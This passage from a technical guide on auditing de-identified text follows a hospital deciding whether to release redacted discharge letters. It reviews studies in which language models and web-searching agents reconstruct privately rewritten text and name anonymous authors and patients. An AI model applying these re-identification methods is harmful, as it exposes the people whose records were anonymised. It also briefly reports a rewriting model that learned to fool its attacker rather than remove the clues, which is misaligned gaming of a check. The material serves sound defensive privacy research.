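Now suppose the program's developers had claimed an ε of 1. No attacker could then be right more than 73% of the time in the long run, so the same 270 correct answers would put the test's lower bound on ε above the claimed upper bound, and both cannot hold. The hospital should first check whether its test used wrong labels, compared a per-word ε with an attack on whole letters, or included pairs of inputs that the guarantee does not cover. Chance could also explain the result, so the hospital should repeat the test with new rewrites. If the result stands, the proof is wrong or the program does not do what the proof describes. In one such case, an audit by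 Tramèr and colleagues found an ε above 2.79 where the developers had claimed 0.21.

Measured leakage below the proven bound does not confirm that a program meets its formal guarantee, because a weak attack can miss even a serious error.

### Reconstructing privately rewritten text

Several research groups have reported that attackers can undo differentially private rewriting. In *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out the best way to guess an original word x from its replacement y. For each candidate x, the attacker multiplies the probability that the program turns x into y by how common x is, then picks the word with the highest product. Knowing the surrounding words can only reduce the attacker's average uncertainty or leave it unchanged. On film reviews at an ε of 4, their practical attack, which also used context, improved the success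 rate by 46.4% over the best earlier attack.

In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave language models rewritten passages from Wikipedia and asked for the originals. At an ε of 12 per word, Llama 2 succeeded on 72% of the passages and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 94%. But the researchers counted a passage as a success if the model restored even one name, date or similar detail, and they assumed that the passages had been in the models' training data.

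One passage was about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest in Copenhagen. The rewriting program had replaced "Copenhagen" with "lewisham", and Claude 3 Opus restored the correct city. The model also named the contest's three presenters, whom the original passage did not mention. It had recognised the event and described it from memory, which it could not do for Farrow's letter.

These attacks do not contradict the guarantee, because reconstruction is a form of later processing and its success is within what ε allows. An ε of 12 allows an output to be about 163,000 times as likely for one input word as for another, and because this program used metric differential privacy, the limit is higher for words that are far apart in meaning. Differential privacy does not guarantee that nobody can guess the input, although Pang and colleagues call it a one-way function that their attack inverts. At smaller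 values of ε, their attack on word-by-word rewriting had no significant effect, as one would expect.

Meisenbacher and colleagues got mixed results with newer models. They used four programs that work word by word to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews, posts from a mental health forum and Enron emails, giving every text in a collection the same total ε. They objected that Tong and colleagues had fixed ε per word, which gives long texts a weaker guarantee than short ones. Language models were then given three worked examples and tried to restore the originals, while a separate program tried to identify each author.

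An author-identifying program trained on ordinary emails was right 9% of the time on emails rewritten by one of the programs at its strictest setting. Its accuracy rose to 29% after GPT-4o mini reconstructed the emails, compared with 38% on the originals. Reconstruction had the opposite effect on reviews rewritten by another program. An attacker trained on rewritten reviews identified 73.5% of the authors before reconstruction, but only 26% when both its training and test reviews had gone through the language model.

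Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that publishers run the reconstruction themselves and release the smoother result. This cannot weaken the guarantee, but it protects people only if the publisher keeps the intermediate version private, because an attacker who has that version can skip the reconstruction.

### The case for proof and the case for testing

Supporters of formal guarantees can point out that a release is permanent, that attackers improve, and that a data holder cannot list every dangerous fact in advance. For example, Dwork and Roth imagine a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An observer might conclude that he has developed diabetes, and that conclusion could harm him even if it was wrong.

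Dwork and Roth question the defence that a method exposes "just a few" people. Those people are often unusual, and may be the ones who most need privacy. Dwork and Roth accept that a society could decide to tolerate exposing them, and offer differential privacy to those who reject that choice.

Supporters of testing can reply that the methods with formal guarantees for text either leak too much or destroy too much of the text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. The study used conversations between people and chatbots, and patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The attacker knew three reworded facts from a person's record and used them to find the matching record in the released collection. A language model then judged how much of the original record the attacker could learn from the match.

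After Microsoft's Azure tool removed identifiers from the patient descriptions, 74% of the information was still available by this measure, down from 85% without redaction. This does not mean that an attacker could identify 74% of the patients. Patient descriptions in exam questions contain few names to begin with, and much of what remained was the medical content that researchers want. The attacker's success in finding the right record is more worrying, because it still found 79% of the records after redaction, compared with 92% before.

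Xin and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with and without differential privacy to write artificial records. In the table, protection is the share of information the attacker could not learn, and usefulness is the share of exam questions a model answered correctly from the released descriptions.

| Patient descriptions | Protection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 69% |
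| Azure | 26% | 67% |
| Artificial, no guarantee | 52% | 61% |
| Artificial, ε = 1,024 | 90% | 42% |
| Artificial, ε = 3 | 92% | 41% |
| No description at all | – | 44% |

With differential privacy, the artificial descriptions were slightly worse than no descriptions at all. One contradicted itself, describing a man in good general health whose examination revealed no abnormalities, then reporting tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a mass in his abdomen. On the chatbot conversations, differential privacy raised measured protection only from 83% to 88%, and the mix of topics drifted further from the original as ε fell.

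The row for ε = 1,024 weakens the simplest arguments for both attack tests and formal guarantees. A guarantee with a factor of e^1,024 is worthless, yet the measured protection was almost the same as at ε = 3. This protection must have come mainly from training that left the text generic and confused. A tester who saw only the 90% would have no assurance against a better attacker. Choosing ε = 1,024 to keep the text useful would also have failed. The experiment does not show that private text has to be this poor, because a larger model might write much better records at the same ε.

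Under local differential privacy, the loss of content is harder to avoid. If ε is small, nobody can reliably tell from one rewritten letter what the original was about, however good the program's language model. Central differential privacy is less restrictive because it hides each person's contribution to a collection, so what many patients have in common can survive. But it needs many patients. Dwork and Roth note that differential privacy works poorly when a study publishes a very large number of measurements on a small group of people.

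The evidence supports advocates of formal proofs on what an attack can establish, and advocates of testing on how useful today's text with formal privacy guarantees is to readers. Even a publisher who has a proof can benefit from testing, which can catch programming errors and show whether text released with a large ε leaks a lot in practice.

### What a guarantee would cost the hospital

The attacks on the hospital's redacted letters give a lower bound on leakage but no upper bound. With 300,000 equally likely candidates, the stranger's 2.3% success rate would be impossible against any program with a local ε below 8.9 per letter.

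Replacing words at an ε of 3 each would not achieve this, since the total for Farrow's letter would be 225. A local ε of 3 for the whole letter would achieve it, but researchers could no longer rely on any letter to learn who fell, from what, or how the patient recovered. The hospital could also train a model on all 2,000 letters and publish artificial ones, though 2,000 is few for this purpose and the records from GPT-2 give reason for caution. Conformal certificates, another kind of statistical guarantee, limit an average error on similar texts but do not cover every attacker.

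If researchers mainly need numbers, the hospital can offer a strong privacy guarantee with little loss of accuracy. Suppose about 100 of the 2,000 patients have an addiction. Adding or removing one patient changes that count by at most one, so the hospital can publish it with an ε of 1 by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1. Researchers might see 99 or 102. If they want 20 different counts and the hospital keeps the total ε at 1, each count gets an ε of 0.05 and the average error grows to 20. That error would still be acceptable for the number of patients who broke a hip, but too large for something as rare as falling while tuning an organ.

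## Interpreting an attack that finds little

Suppose the stranger had named none of the 300 sampled patients instead of 12. The 300 letters might still be harder to attack than the rest by chance, and another attacker might do better on the same letters. Statistical methods can account for chance in the sampling, but not for the choice of attacker.

### What zero successes in 300 leave open

If an attacker's true success rate over the release is p, it fails on n randomly drawn letters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit U is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

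> U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer.

| Letters attacked without success | 95% upper limit on this attacker's rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

At a rate of 0.99%, the attacker would still find about 20 of the 2,000 patients. An exact calculation for drawing 300 letters from 2,000 lowers this to 18. All of them would be among the 1,700 patients whose letters nobody has tested. The limit is much weaker for small groups. If the attacker finds none of the 15 patients with an addiction, its true rate for them could still be as high as 18%.

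For $8,000, the hospital could attack all 2,000 letters and eliminate the sampling error. Even if the attacker still named nobody, the success rate of the best possible attacker (V*) could be anything up to 100%.

### Two scrambled letters

An extreme example shows how little we may learn about a text from a failed attack. Suppose a clerk scrambles Farrow's original letter by shifting each character forward in the alphabet by a different number of places, using a program that generates the shifts from a four-digit PIN. Another clerk scrambles the same letter with a one-time pad, a list of random shifts as long as the text, which the clerk uses once and then burns.

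Both texts look like random characters to a language model that only reads them. If the clerks scrambled 300 letters each way, the model would probably name nobody in either set, and the hospital would calculate the same 0.99% upper limit for both.

An attacker who has the program can try all 10,000 PINs in a few seconds. Only the right one turns the text back into readable English, so V* is 100%.

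Trying every pad is useless. Suppose the scrambled surname is RDMZHC. The shifts 12, 3, 21, 8, 19 and 6 produce it from FARROW, but 16, 21, 20, 18, 19 and 13 produce it from BISHOP, and the clerk was equally likely to pick either list. For any original x and any scrambled text y of n characters, exactly one pad turns x into y, so

> P(y | x) = 1 ÷ 26^n

This probability is the same for every x, so the scrambled text reveals nothing about the original except its length.

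The test results are identical, so the hospital can tell the two methods apart only by knowing how they work. Redacted letters are more like the text scrambled with a PIN, because they still contain clues that someone can combine with a newspaper report or a workshop's staff page to identify the person.

### Five models and the same 15,136 reviews

Attackers can also differ widely on ordinary text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The models saw one review at a time and had to name its author, without web search, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

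| Model | Reviews whose author it named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

A tester who attacked 300 of these reviews with DeepSeek alone would expect about 16 successes and would report, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 8%. That bound would be correct for DeepSeek, but Fable's rate on the same reviews is about seven times DeepSeek's. Differences in reasoning effort may explain some of the variation between models, but DeepSeek came last despite running at a high setting.

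The models cannot have memorised who wrote these reviews, because neither the texts nor the reviewers' names were ever public. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had access to the reviews as a co-chair of the conference. He ran all the experiments on them himself and sent the models only the text of each review.

The models had information about many of the reviewers from their other writing. Desai and colleagues gave Fable only each reviewer's name and had it rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Fable correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

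Some reviewers revealed their identity by citing their own papers. In a separate set of 1,559 signed journal reviews, Fable identified 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of the others. Writing style also helped the models. When Gemini rewrote a smaller set of private reviews to disguise their style but keep their content, the success rate of two attackers fell from about 41% to about 15%.

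The 55% does not apply to discharge letters, because doctors write those and the hospital wants to protect the patients. The spread between the models and the effect of familiarity are more relevant. If the model has no information about most of the 300 sampled patients, the attack may find nothing even though a well-known patient among the other 1,700 would be easy to identify. The hospital can prompt the model to rate its familiarity with each of the 2,000 names, under the contract that forbids the provider to keep them, and then attack the letters of the patients rated as familiar. Some of these patients will only share a name with somebody famous.

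### Text rewritten until a model fails

A failed attack means even less if somebody has edited the text until that attacker failed. Staab and colleagues proposed such a method in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025). Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, describe its steps:

1. A language model reads the text and guesses personal attributes such as age, location and income, explaining which clues it used.
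2. A second model, the anonymiser, receives these guesses and edits the text to remove or blur the clues.
3. The first model attacks the edited text, and the cycle repeats until it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 both to attack the text and to anonymize it, which protected people much better than commercial redaction tools did for the same loss of content. Kim and colleagues then trained one small model to do both jobs, so that a hospital could run it without sending letters to an outside company.

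Retesting the finished text with the attacker used in this loop reveals little, because the loop runs until that attacker fails. The hospital would make the same mistake if it removed the clues from the 12 letters in which the stranger had named the patient and then retested the same 300 letters. It should instead apply a stricter rule to all the letters and test a new random sample from the 1,700.

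An anonymiser can learn to fool its own attacker without removing the clues. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trained a small model to rewrite online comments, using a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model as the attacker. One variant penalised the rewriter only when the attacker guessed correctly. The rewriter learned to keep a revealing detail but reword it just enough to make the attacker guess wrong. GLM-5, a stronger model, then inferred 43% of the attributes in a set of difficult texts. When the researchers instead penalised the rewriter for every confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong, GLM-5 inferred 38%. The variant that penalised only correct guesses also preserved more of the original meaning, so lighter editing may explain part of the difference.

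Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also used GLM-5 to examine comments that three commercial or openly available models had anonymised with the loop by Staab and colleagues. It correctly inferred 37% to 45% of the attributes, compared with 62% from the original comments. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, and others may have relied on clues that remained because the loop ran out of rounds. Even so, another model could still infer many of the attributes from the anonymised comments.

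A weak attacker can also damage the text if the anonymiser edits in response to its reports. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, found that small models often report "ghost leaks", clues that do not exist or barely matter. The anonymiser then deletes harmless passages until only a bland summary is left. The paper adds a third model that checks each reported leak before the anonymiser edits the text, and uses a much larger model to test the result.

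### Rewritten text against agents that search the web

The attackers in these loops guess attributes from the text alone. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether the edited text also withstands an agent that can search the web. They took 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an earlier attack had found a plausible person, anonymised them in several ways, and ran three agents on each version.

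Their own method, AURA, starts with a web-searching model that lists the details most likely to identify this person. The loop then removes those details as well as the usual attributes. Finally, a model writes several replacements for each changed passage, and the program picks a version that leaks little and keeps as much useful content as possible.

| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
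|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87% |
| Loop by Staab and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| AURA, using GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The AURA row shows the danger of relying on one attacker. A tester with only Gemini would have reported no successes, while GPT-5.4-mini named six people from the same 53 texts. The differentially private program, DP-MLM, stopped every agent at this setting, but it also removed everything a researcher might have wanted from the interviews.

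These rates would be lower for ordinary interviews, since the researchers chose 53 that an agent had already linked to someone. An agent could also return several names, and one match was enough to count as a success. As in the earlier attacks on these interviews, no participant confirmed a match. Li, Wen and Li do not claim that AURA protects against future models.

The true answers are known for the simulated interviews in *AgentDoxx*, the study from Northeastern University. Wen and Li took 143 of these interviews that at least one attacker had solved, applied several defences to them, and ran 12 set-ups on each version.

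| Version of the interviews | Average of 12 attackers | Best attacker | GPT-4.1 Mini without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defences | 75% | 97% | 11% |
| Names masked by Presidio | 62% | 85% | 6% |
| Names masked, then paraphrased | 46% | 66% | 5% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35% | 56% | 3% |
| Identifying details replaced by false ones | 34% | 57% | 6% |

Every version would have looked fairly safe if the only attacker had been GPT-4.1 Mini without search. Presidio changed less than half a percent of the characters, because most clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a number of years. False details halved the average success rate but blocked every attacker on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the stronger models treated the false details as transcription errors, because they contradicted the rest of the interview, and still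 named the right person.

### The case for trusting a negative result

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) report much better results for medical text. They pseudonymised four collections of documents, replacing names and other identifiers with invented ones or with tags such as "person". They ran 13 detection programs on every document and replaced whatever any of them flagged. In an article about the work, which has the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

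The strongest evidence comes from 58,636 Enron emails. One attack collected the words around each person's name in some emails and used them to identify the same person among 3,697 candidates in other emails. It ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original emails but only 0.9% of the time after replacement. A version trained on examples reached 3.9%, still 146 times the rate of random guessing.

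This failure is informative because the attack worked when Maier and colleagues deliberately weakened the protection. When they replaced a word only if at least two detectors agreed, the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5.1%, and when all the detectors had to agree, it rose to 25.5%. A second attack tried to match invented names to real ones by frequency. It recovered no identities with a public list of name frequencies, and at most one per collection even with the true frequencies, which a real attacker would not have.

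The evidence is weaker for the 400 German discharge letters, the collection closest to the hospital's. The detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, and the trained linking attack succeeded in about one of 138 attempts (0.7%). But even with the unmodified letters, it had succeeded in only 2.7% of attempts. Maier and colleagues write that the low figures "describe the corpus more than the protection", because more than half the people appeared in just one document and discharge letters use similar words about everyone.

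A more basic problem with using these letters to judge re-identification is that the names in them are invented. The researchers inserted them because another institution had already removed the real ones. An invented name has no real connection to the illness, job or accident in the letter, so no attacker could infer it from them. The test therefore measures how well the detectors find names, but not whether the remaining details identify the patient. Dates also stayed in the letters by design.

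The language-model attacker in the study was also limited. It saw one replaced name and had to choose the real one from a list of ten, without searching the web. On court judgments, it was right 34% of the time when the replacement was a tag, but only 11% of the time when it was an invented name, close to the 10% expected by chance. Both versions hide the same words, and an attacker who knows the method can turn the invented names into tags, so a tester who saw only the 11% would have missed the leakage. The model probably remembered some of the public judgments and was distracted by the invented names.

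Maier concludes that leaks come from identifiers the detectors missed. This fits the attacks in the study, but not Wen and Li's interviews, where agents identified most people from details other than names. If the 13 detectors replaced "Edwin Farrow" with an invented name but kept the references to the organs and the chapel gallery, his colleague would still recognise him. The detectors also replaced 13% of the ordinary words in the German letters, so they might remove such a clue by accident.

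The Erlangen study is good evidence that a hospital can now automatically remove nearly all names from its letters, and that simple attacks on the invented names fail. It does not establish that the patients are safe from someone who reads the rest of the letters.

### What makes a failure more convincing

How much a failed attack should reassure the hospital depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the letters were unsafe. Call this probability d. Let b be the hospital's estimate, before the test, of the probability that a capable attacker could name at least 5% of the patients. If the test finds nobody, the estimate should fall to

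> b · (1 − d) ÷ (b · (1 − d) + 1 − b)

This assumes that the test would also find nobody if the letters were safe. Suppose b is 50%. If d is 90%, a failed attack lowers the estimate to 9%. If d is 20%, it lowers the estimate only to 44%, and the hospital has learned very little. Planted letters with known answers give a rough estimate of d for the attackers in the test, but nobody can measure d for an attacker that does not exist yet.

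Using several attackers raises d only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent attackers that would each detect the problem half the time have a joint d of 75%, and if both fail, the estimate falls from 50% to 20%. If they always succeed and fail together, the estimate falls only to 33%, the same as after one attacker fails. Models from different developers may still share a weakness. All of Wen and Li's searching attackers used the same search service, so none of them could find a page missing from its index. The hospital should therefore vary the search engine and the method of attack as well as the model.

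The way a tester accesses a model can also affect how often it answers. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through the coding tool Claude Code, but for only 14 when they connected to it directly.

Human experts are useful mainly because they may know things the agents cannot find. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), researchers and language models read the titles and abstracts of papers and tried to narrow down the author from candidates who worked on similar topics. The researchers kept the true author among their choices in only 22% of cases, and the models did considerably better. So the hospital should not expect a panel of doctors to outperform its agents at searching or at noticing patterns in text. But a retired reporter from Ardmouth might remember an accident that never reached the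 web. The hospital could ask two such people to read 30 letters each under a confidentiality agreement. If neither recognises anyone, each could still have a true success rate of up to 9.5%, according to the table at the start of this section.

If extra effort stops producing extra successes, that is also reassuring, but successes can level off and then rise again as effort increases. Desai and colleagues raised Fable's reasoning effort on comments by Reddit users about whom it had little information.

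| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors named | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |

A tester who compared the first two settings would have concluded that more effort did not help. The comparison of low with maximum effort includes only 19 accounts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise is large. For users the model knew very well, accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% at every setting.

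Results from repeated runs can also level off misleadingly. Over five runs on Reddit comments, Fable named the right author every time for 25% of the comments and never for 63%, so more runs of the same kind would probably have added few successes. Opus 5.5, released seven weeks before Fable, named only 17% of these authors in a single run, against Fable's 31%. If repeated runs of Opus had also levelled off, they would have shown only how many authors Opus could name.

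### How quickly a result ages

The hospital can estimate how quickly its result will become outdated by running older models on the same letters. In Wen and Li's results on the interviews with masked names, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 27% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79% at its highest reasoning setting. The two models may differ in size as well as age, so the increase may not all come from progress over time.

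If models from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 all name none of the 300 patients, the hospital has no sign of a trend, though a later model could still succeed. If they name zero, one and then four patients, the hospital should expect the next model to name more, even though four out of 300 is a low rate.

A safe letter can become unsafe because models improve or because new information is published. The Ardmouth newspaper could put its archive online, or the organ workshop could publish a history with photographs of its staff. Either could supply the missing link between the chapel gallery and Edwin Farrow, even if the letter and the model stayed the same.

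The hospital can repeat the test whenever a new leading model is released, and this is worth doing as long as it can still act on the result. It can redact more or withhold the letters before publication, but it cannot recall copies that others make once the letters are published.

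## Deciding on a release and reporting the test

Once the attacks are over, the hospital can publish the letters, redact them further, restrict who may read them, or withhold them. Before the first run, it wrote down that it would not publish if the lower limit on the stranger's success rate was above 0.5%. The stranger named 12 of the 300 sampled patients, which puts the lower limit at 2.3%, so the hospital cannot put the letters on the web as they are.

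The hospital can use the search logs to choose among the other options. If the stranger found most of the 12 by matching a job to a newspaper report, the clerks can use broader terms for jobs and accidents in all 2,000 letters and test a new sample. If a different detail identified each patient, a new rule will probably miss the next such detail, and restricting access is safer. If researchers mainly need totals, the hospital can withhold the letters and publish noisy counts.

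### Thresholds for re-identification risk

Some regulators set numeric limits on re-identification risk. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner did so for tables with one row per person in its *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016). The highest acceptable risk is 0.1 if re-identification would be a minor invasion of privacy, 0.075 if moderate, and 0.05 if serious. The risk for a row is 1 divided by the number of rows with the same indirect identifiers, so a limit of 0.05 requires groups of at least 20 people.

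*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of 0.09 from the 2016 guidelines, but they don't contain it. That value matches the October 2025 update. A summary by the law firm BLG, *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025), gives the new limits as 9% for a low impact on privacy and below 5% for a high impact.

Discharge letters have no fixed columns, but the hospital can still estimate Farrow's risk. Only 75 of the 300,000 people it serves are 61-year-old men from Ardmouth, so his letter is probably the only one of the 2,000 about such a man. If so, his risk is 1, which is 20 times the strictest limit.

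For a public release, IPC Ontario uses the row with the highest risk and assumes that somebody will attack. The 2025 update keeps this assumption. In *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l’anonymisation des renseignements personnels*, the privacy specialist Palisson (2026) calls it a serious conceptual error. The assumption is reasonable for the hospital, since an attack costs about four dollars a letter.

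If only named recipients get the data, IPC Ontario uses the average risk, provided that no row exceeds 0.33, or at most 0.5. It multiplies this average by the probability of an attack, taking the likeliest of a deliberate attack by the recipient, a data breach and an accidental recognition. For a deliberate attack, the suggested values run from 0.05 for a well-controlled recipient with little motive to 0.6 for the opposite. For an accidental recognition, the probability is

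> 1 − (1 − p)^m

where p is the share of the population that the data could describe and m is the number of people a recipient knows, usually about 150. The letters cover 0.67% of the people the hospital serves, so a local researcher has a 63% chance of knowing at least one patient. A researcher from another region might know none. The hospital should therefore prefer a distant institute, but Farrow's letter would still exceed the cap for a single row and need more redaction.

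Canada's federal privacy regulator has accepted a combination of altered data and restricted access. Mondaq's *Anonymization pitfalls* describes the regulator's investigation of mobility data that the Public Health Agency of Canada used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The regulator found that aggregation, supervised access and contracts banning re-identification together made the risk small enough. Aggregated movements contain far less information about each person than a discharge letter does, so the hospital cannot assume that a contract would reduce its risk as much.

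A hospital can't justify publishing by comparing the stranger's 4% with the limit of 5%, because the 4% is an average and the rule for public releases concerns the most exposed person. Farrow's risk is at least 72%. The 4% is also only what one attacker achieved, so an attack can show that a release breaks a limit, but not that it meets one. IPC Ontario recommends staged attacks as a supplement to the calculation, for high-risk data or every few years.

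The limits also cover only whether an attacker can tell which row belongs to whom. If 20 men shared Farrow's age, town and job, and all 20 letters mentioned heavy drinking, the risk would be an acceptable 0.05, yet his neighbour would learn that he drinks heavily. Palisson criticises the 2025 update for setting such inferences aside.

### Conformal Privacy Auditing

Huang and colleagues propose Conformal Privacy Auditing, which turns an attacker's guesses about each free-text document into a set of candidates that contains the right person with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The size of the set gives a number for each document, and they suggest holding back or further redacting any document whose set is too small.

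The attacker first divides its probability among all the candidates for a document x. Each candidate y then gets a score:

> s(x, y) = sum of p(y′ | x) over all candidates y′ with p(y′ | x) ≥ p(y | x)

In other words, the tester goes down the attacker's list from the likeliest candidate and adds up the probabilities until y is included.

The next step is calibration. The tester runs the attacker on n documents with known answers, calculates the score of the right person in each, and sorts these scores. If α is the accepted share of misses, the threshold q is the score in position

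> (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

For a new document, the set contains every candidate with a score of q or less.

Suppose the hospital calibrates on 19 letters and accepts a 10% miss rate. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is, say, 0.92. The attacker then considers five candidates for each of two new letters.

| Place in the attacker's list | Farrow's letter: probability | Score | Routine letter: probability | Score |
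|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .55 (Farrow) | .55 | .30 | .30 |
| 2 | .30 (the other organ builder) | .85 | .25 | .55 |
| 3 | .10 | .95 | .20 | .75 |
| 4 | .03 | .98 | .15 | .90 |
| 5 | .02 | 1.00 | .10 | 1.00 |

The set for Farrow's letter contains the two organ builders, and the set for the routine letter contains four people. A limit of 0.09 corresponds to a set of about 11 people, so the hospital would hold back both letters.

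The guarantee requires that the new letter be exchangeable with the calibration letters, meaning that their order carries no information. Drawing all of them at random from the same release ensures this. The right person's score in the new letter is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it falls in the lowest 18, and therefore within the threshold, 90% of the time. This holds for any attacker, good or bad, as long as the right person is on its list.

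### The same judgments with more side information

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 1,268 court judgments in TAB. The attacker had a profile of every case and ranked the profiles by how closely their words matched a redacted judgment. The researchers varied what the profiles contained and accepted a 5% miss rate.

| Profiles contain | First guess right | Sets that include the right case | Median set size |
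|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 5.2% | 92.9% | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1 |
| Case text | 99.4% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Keywords, with search clues from a language model | 71.5% | 97.0% | 20 |

The same redacted judgments look almost untraceable in the first row but almost unprotected in the third. Hiding indirect identifiers as well helped only a little. The first guess was still right 87.2% of the time with keyword profiles, where the median set grew to four, and 96.4% with case text.

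These two attackers know much more than the stranger in the hospital example. Their keywords and case text came from the court's records, so they resemble someone who already has much of the original. Nobody outside the hospital has a comparable profile of Farrow. So the experiment is better evidence of how much side information matters than of how many patients a stranger could identify.

### What a large set does not show

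A small set is evidence of leakage because the attacker has narrowed the candidates that far, but a large set may only mean that the attacker is poor. The second and fourth rows of the table use the same judgments and keyword profiles, yet the median set grew from one case to 20 because the language model's clues made the search worse. An attacker that ranked the cases at random could also get valid sets, of about 1,205 cases each. Huang and colleagues write that the metadata result certifies "substantial residual uncertainty", but that uncertainty is specific to the attacker that produced the result. They acknowledge that the method gives no protection against attackers nobody has thought of.

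The size of the set also doesn't show how good the attacker's first guess is. Picking at random from a valid set of 20 would be right about 5% of the time, but the attacker's first choice was right 71.5% of the time. Under a limit of 0.09, the hospital would still release these judgments, because 1 ÷ 20 is 0.05. Huang and colleagues warn that 1 divided by the set size is not a probability of re-identification, yet their rule for holding back documents compares it with a limit meant for such a probability. The average set size was 20.1, almost the same as the median, so the sets barely differed in size and the rule would have either released nearly all the judgments or held back nearly all of them.

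Very confident attackers cause another problem. If the attacker in the small example gave Farrow 95%, his score would be .95, above the threshold of .92. Everyone else would score even higher, so the set would be empty. The hospital would still hold back the letter if it treated an empty set as a small one. But if an attacker gave the right patient 100% in every letter, every candidate would score 1, the threshold would be 1, and each set would contain the whole pool, making a perfect attacker look useless. The tester can avoid this by using each candidate's place in the list as the score, which Huang and colleagues also tried. But every letter then gets a set of the same size, so the hospital can no longer use set size to decide which letters to hold back.

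The 95% is an average over documents. Ordinary letters make up nine-tenths of the release, so the average would still be 95% if the sets included the right person for all of them but for only half of the unusual letters.

The guarantee also does not hold when the attacker or the text changes. When Huang and colleagues calibrated on one TAB release and tested on the version with indirect identifiers hidden, the share of sets containing the right case fell from 96.5% to 92.3%. On blog posts, they calibrated with an attacker that had ten known posts by each author. The share of sets containing the right author was 94% for that attacker and 83.5% for one that had a single post per author. Shortlists can also break the guarantee. In one test, a shortlist of 50 candidates left out the right person 16% of the time, and only 84% of the sets included them.

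The hospital can still use the method to decide which letters to examine first. It can calibrate on the 300 tested letters, run the attacker on the other 1,700, and have clerks read those with the smallest sets. It should not treat a large set as a reason to release a letter.

### The report on the hospital letters

Drug companies already write such reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) cover clinical documents that companies publish under European and Canadian rules, and require a low or very low risk of re-identification. The agency's *Guidance on the anonymisation of clinical reports for the purpose of publication* recommends that companies identify possible adversaries and plausible attacks, set a risk threshold and document the process. A report on an attack test needs more detail, because readers have to judge how good the attackers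 were. Here is the hospital's report, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A stranger tries to name the patient in a letter. An acquaintance tries to find a known patient's letter. Both can search the web and know the redaction rule. Not tested: staff who can read the originals, and intelligence agencies |
| Sample | 300 of 2,000 letters, drawn at random |
| Source of the true answers | The patient database for names, and lists agreed by two clerks for addiction and mental illness |
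| Attackers and dates | Two leading models, with versions, prompts and settings attached, and two simple programs. Run from 2 to 13 November 2026 at up to $4 a letter, and up to $200 for each of 20 letters |
| Priors | Stranger: 1 in 300,000. Acquaintance: 1 in 2,000 |
| Stranger's results | 12 right names, 3 wrong, 279 "don't know", 6 refusals by both models. Success rate 4%, lower limit 2.3% |
| Acquaintance's results | 171 right letters, 9 wrong, 120 "don't know". Success rate 57%, lower limit 52% |
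| Addiction | Found in 10 of the 15 patients who have one, lower limit 42%. Wrongly claimed for 2 of the other 285 |
| Controls | The stranger found 14 of 20 volunteers, and named somebody for 1 of 30 invented patients. With the right letter removed, the acquaintance chose a wrong one for 8 of 300 patients |
| Near misses | In 4 of the stranger's "don't know" answers, the right name had appeared in the search results |
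| Worst case | One patient, named in 18 of 20 new runs, lower limit 72% |
| Decision | No publication on the web. Broader terms for jobs and accidents, then a new test on 300 other letters. If the stranger finds nobody, access for one research institute outside the region |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027, or the release of a clearly stronger model |

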